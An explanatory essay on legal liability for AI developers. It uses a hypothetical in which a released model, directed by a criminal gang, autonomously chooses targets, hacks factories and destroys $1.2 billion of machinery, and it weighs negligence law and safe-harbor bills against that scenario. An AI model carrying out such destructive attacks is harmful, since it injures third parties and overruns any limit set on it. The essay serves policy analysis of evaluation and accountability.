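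Suppose Marlow 5 passes Marlow's hacking test, which allows 2.5 million tokens per task, and Marlow releases the model without extra safeguards. A criminal gang then tells the model to shut down factories until their owners pay. The model chooses its own targets, breaks in and wrecks machinery worth $1.2 billion, including $30 million at one steelmaker. Nobody finds the gang, so either Marlow pays for the steelmaker's machinery or the steelmaker and its insurer do.

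### How the steelmaker would sue today

The steelmaker's most likely claim is negligence. The steelmaker would have to show that Marlow owed it a duty of reasonable care, that Marlow breached this duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime unless the crime was foreseeable. Marlow would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee this one, because its own safety framework covers hacking. The broken machinery also helps the steelmaker's case, because many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should allow some claims for purely financial losses when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

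To decide whether Marlow was careless, a court might compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose account monitoring costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent:

(2% − 1%) × $1.2 billion = $12 million

On these figures, Marlow was careless to leave out the monitoring. Its experts would dispute both percentages, and it could also argue that the gang would have evaded the monitoring or used another company's model.

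Most of the evidence would be in Marlow's files. The steelmaker could demand it once the lawsuit began, but the Future of Life Institute (2026) considers proving negligence an "impossible burden" when the important decisions happen inside a few laboratories. Ramakrishnan suggests a smaller change, borrowed from product liability law, that would let a jury infer carelessness from some kinds of model behavior without identifying the exact mistake.

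The steelmaker could also claim that the model was a defective product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI* a court let such a claim proceed against a chatbot developer, though how far that reasoning extends to a general model is unsettled. The main federal hacking law is less useful because it requires intent, and when an agent hacks someone without any human wanting it to, there may be nobody with that intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

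Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the other parts of the claim. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill addressed concerns about whether existing law could handle AI's particular risks.

In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and courts presume a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A developer's failure to test could therefore help a victim's case, if the court accepts that the testing duty is such a requirement. But only individuals can claim, so the steelmaker couldn't use the directive.

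### How test results count in court

Marlow would argue that it took care, citing its test, its compliance with its published framework, and the similar tests other developers ran. A jury could give this some weight, but following the law or industry custom doesn't usually settle a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

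The steelmaker could reply that a reasonable developer would have spent a few thousand dollars on the larger test, with 50 million tokens per task.

Test results can also hurt the developer. If Marlow had run the larger test, seen a dangerous result and released the model anyway, the steelmaker could show that Marlow knew of the danger and might win punitive damages as well as the $30 million. Skipping a test that Marlow had promised in its framework would be risky too. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence, though it is an open question whether courts would apply this to SB 53.

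A lawyer might therefore advise Marlow not to run the larger test. This advice is worse than it sounds, because a company can be negligent over risks it should have known about as well as those it did know about. Still, a victim will find it much easier to win a lawsuit with an alarming internal report than with an expert's opinion that the company should have run the test.

### Four kinds of protection

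| Protection | What it does | What happens to the steelmaker's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Bars the claim if the developer meets the conditions | Fails, even if Marlow was careless |
| Affirmative defense | Defeats the claim if the developer proves it met the conditions | Fails if Marlow proves this |
| Rebuttable presumption | Makes the court assume the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim shows otherwise | Can succeed, but needs stronger evidence |
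| Cap on damages | Limits what the developer pays | Can succeed, but may not cover the whole loss |

An affirmative defense can be almost as strong as immunity, because the victim loses under either one once the developer proves that it met the conditions. The gap between these two protections and a presumption is larger, because a presumption still lets the victim argue that the test was poor.

Nuclear power is an example of how a liability cap can work. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. In return, the law limits their total liability, now to about $16 billion per accident. None of the bills below is known to rely on such a cap.

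### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil suits over its AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The card covers, among other things, how the developer evaluated the product and what its limits are, while the specification describes how the developer wants it to behave. The developer may redact trade secrets only in limited circumstances and must give professionals clear documentation of the product's limitations and failure modes, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*. It must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering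 an important new failure. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

Sen. Cynthia Lummis says her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). She is right, and the bill wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits over the gang's attack, because criminals aren't serving clients. The bill makes some sense for a doctor, who can check a model's suggestion before acting on it. But immunity depends on disclosure, so a developer that honestly described a few weak tests could qualify. The bill is still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse with this Congress, and since Lummis did not seek re-election, another senator would have to revive it.

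### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, directly addresses catastrophes. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. It would automatically meet the publication conditions if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

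The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), critical harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries and at least $1 billion in property damage. The definition also covers a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

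The steelmaker's damage is over $1 billion, and the model chose and attacked the targets itself. Marlow had published both documents. Running a test that was too small looks careless rather than reckless, because Marlow didn't know the true result. The steelmaker would therefore get nothing from Marlow and have to rely on its own insurance.

If the gang had stopped after $800 million of damage, the shield would not have applied and Marlow could have faced claims for the full amount, whereas at $1.2 billion it would owe nothing. A developer facing a serious incident would therefore be better off if the damage grew enough to trigger the shield. Supporters could answer that only catastrophic claims threaten to bankrupt a developer, so only those need a shield. But a cap on liability would also limit the developer's losses, without cutting them to zero as the harm increased.

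OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which included public safety plans and incident reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly page. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

### California SB 813

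California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally had the strongest link between outside assessment and legal protection, but almost all of that link was removed before the bill passed.

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Pillsbury describes the legal protection that came with certification as an affirmative defense against certain civil claims, while the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls it civil immunity. By May, the protection had become a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

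Suppose the May version had become law and one of these organizations had certified Marlow 5. The court would presume that Marlow had been careful, but the steelmaker could challenge this with the published research on token budgets and the low price of a larger test. If that evidence convinced the jury, and the jury also found that better precautions would have stopped the attack, Marlow would pay the $30 million. If the steelmaker could show only that experts disagreed, it would probably lose. Unlike SB 3444, this rule lets a court examine whether the test was any good.

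Governor Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under a standard identified through this system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", and failing to comply with such a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

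Negligence law already treats a good audit in much the same way. But this law gives the jury a clearer reason to take the audit seriously, and still lets the steelmaker argue that the auditors used too few tokens.

### Federal proposals, for and against developers

The Trump administration's position is less clear. Its national AI framework, according to The Fulcrum, holds that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools. If Congress made that law, Marlow might escape the steelmaker's claim without having tested anything. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for what a model does by itself and users for what they tell it to do. The factory attack involves both, and Eastland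 (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents exist for dividing the responsibility.

Other federal drafts would make developers easier to sue. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making developers civilly and criminally liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

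Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a House discussion draft of 7 October 2026, goes furthest on civil claims. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm their agents caused even if the developers had taken reasonable care. If the factory attack counted as such harm, Marlow would have to pay the steelmaker whether it had used 2.5 million tokens or 50 million. Marlow might still be able to argue that the gang was responsible for the harm because of the instructions it gave.

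Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Reuters reported after the midterm elections that they were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)). That makes a broad federal shield from lawsuits less likely in the next Congress, though President Trump could veto a bill that made suing easier.

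### Is the trade worth making?

Supporters of safe harbors argue that companies will test more if their own results can't be used against them. Companies have reason to worry, since an alarming report could be a victim's best evidence. But shielding them from liability for every harm would greatly weaken victims' rights. Legislators could instead require the tests, as the EU does, and leave those rights intact. Offering protection in exchange for testing makes most sense where a legislature can't pass a mandate, or where it wants developers to do much more than a mandate requires.

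Predictability is a better argument for protection. Marlow can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and a small developer may be unable to buy insurance against that uncertainty. A list of conditions for protection would help both. However, strict liability, under which the developer pays regardless of care, would also remove the dispute over what was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. But a developer that did everything right would still pay, and might hold back a useful model as a result.

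Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters. If Marlow is worth $5 billion and contributes to a $50 billion catastrophe, it can pay at most a tenth of the damage before it goes bankrupt. It might be worth giving up this weak deterrent in exchange for serious testing. Compulsory insurance would strengthen the deterrent, though insurers may refuse to cover the largest losses.

Offering developers legal protection in exchange for testing fails if the tests are weak. SB 3444 would have accepted published documents, and a private certifier might lower its standards to attract customers. The Reason Foundation called SB 813's original approach novel but urged caution about who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort. A state agency could withdraw protection from developers whose tests are poor, if it had the expertise to judge the tests.

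Even a good test can reduce safety if passing it ends the developer's liability. In the earlier example, monitoring costs $5 million a year and prevents $12 million in expected damage. If Marlow has to pay for the damage, the monitoring saves it money. If Marlow is immune from liability for that damage, its only reasons to spend the $5 million are its reputation and its customers. A presumption preserves more of the incentive, because a victim can rebut it by pointing to the missing monitoring.

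The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers combining ordinary lawsuits, immunity in exchange for safety measures, and no-fault compensation. A compensation fund would address the steelmaker's main complaint about immunity, that it would bear a loss it could do little to prevent. Marlow would gain nothing from better tests if every developer paid the same fee into the fund, but charging more for riskier models would require someone to assess them.
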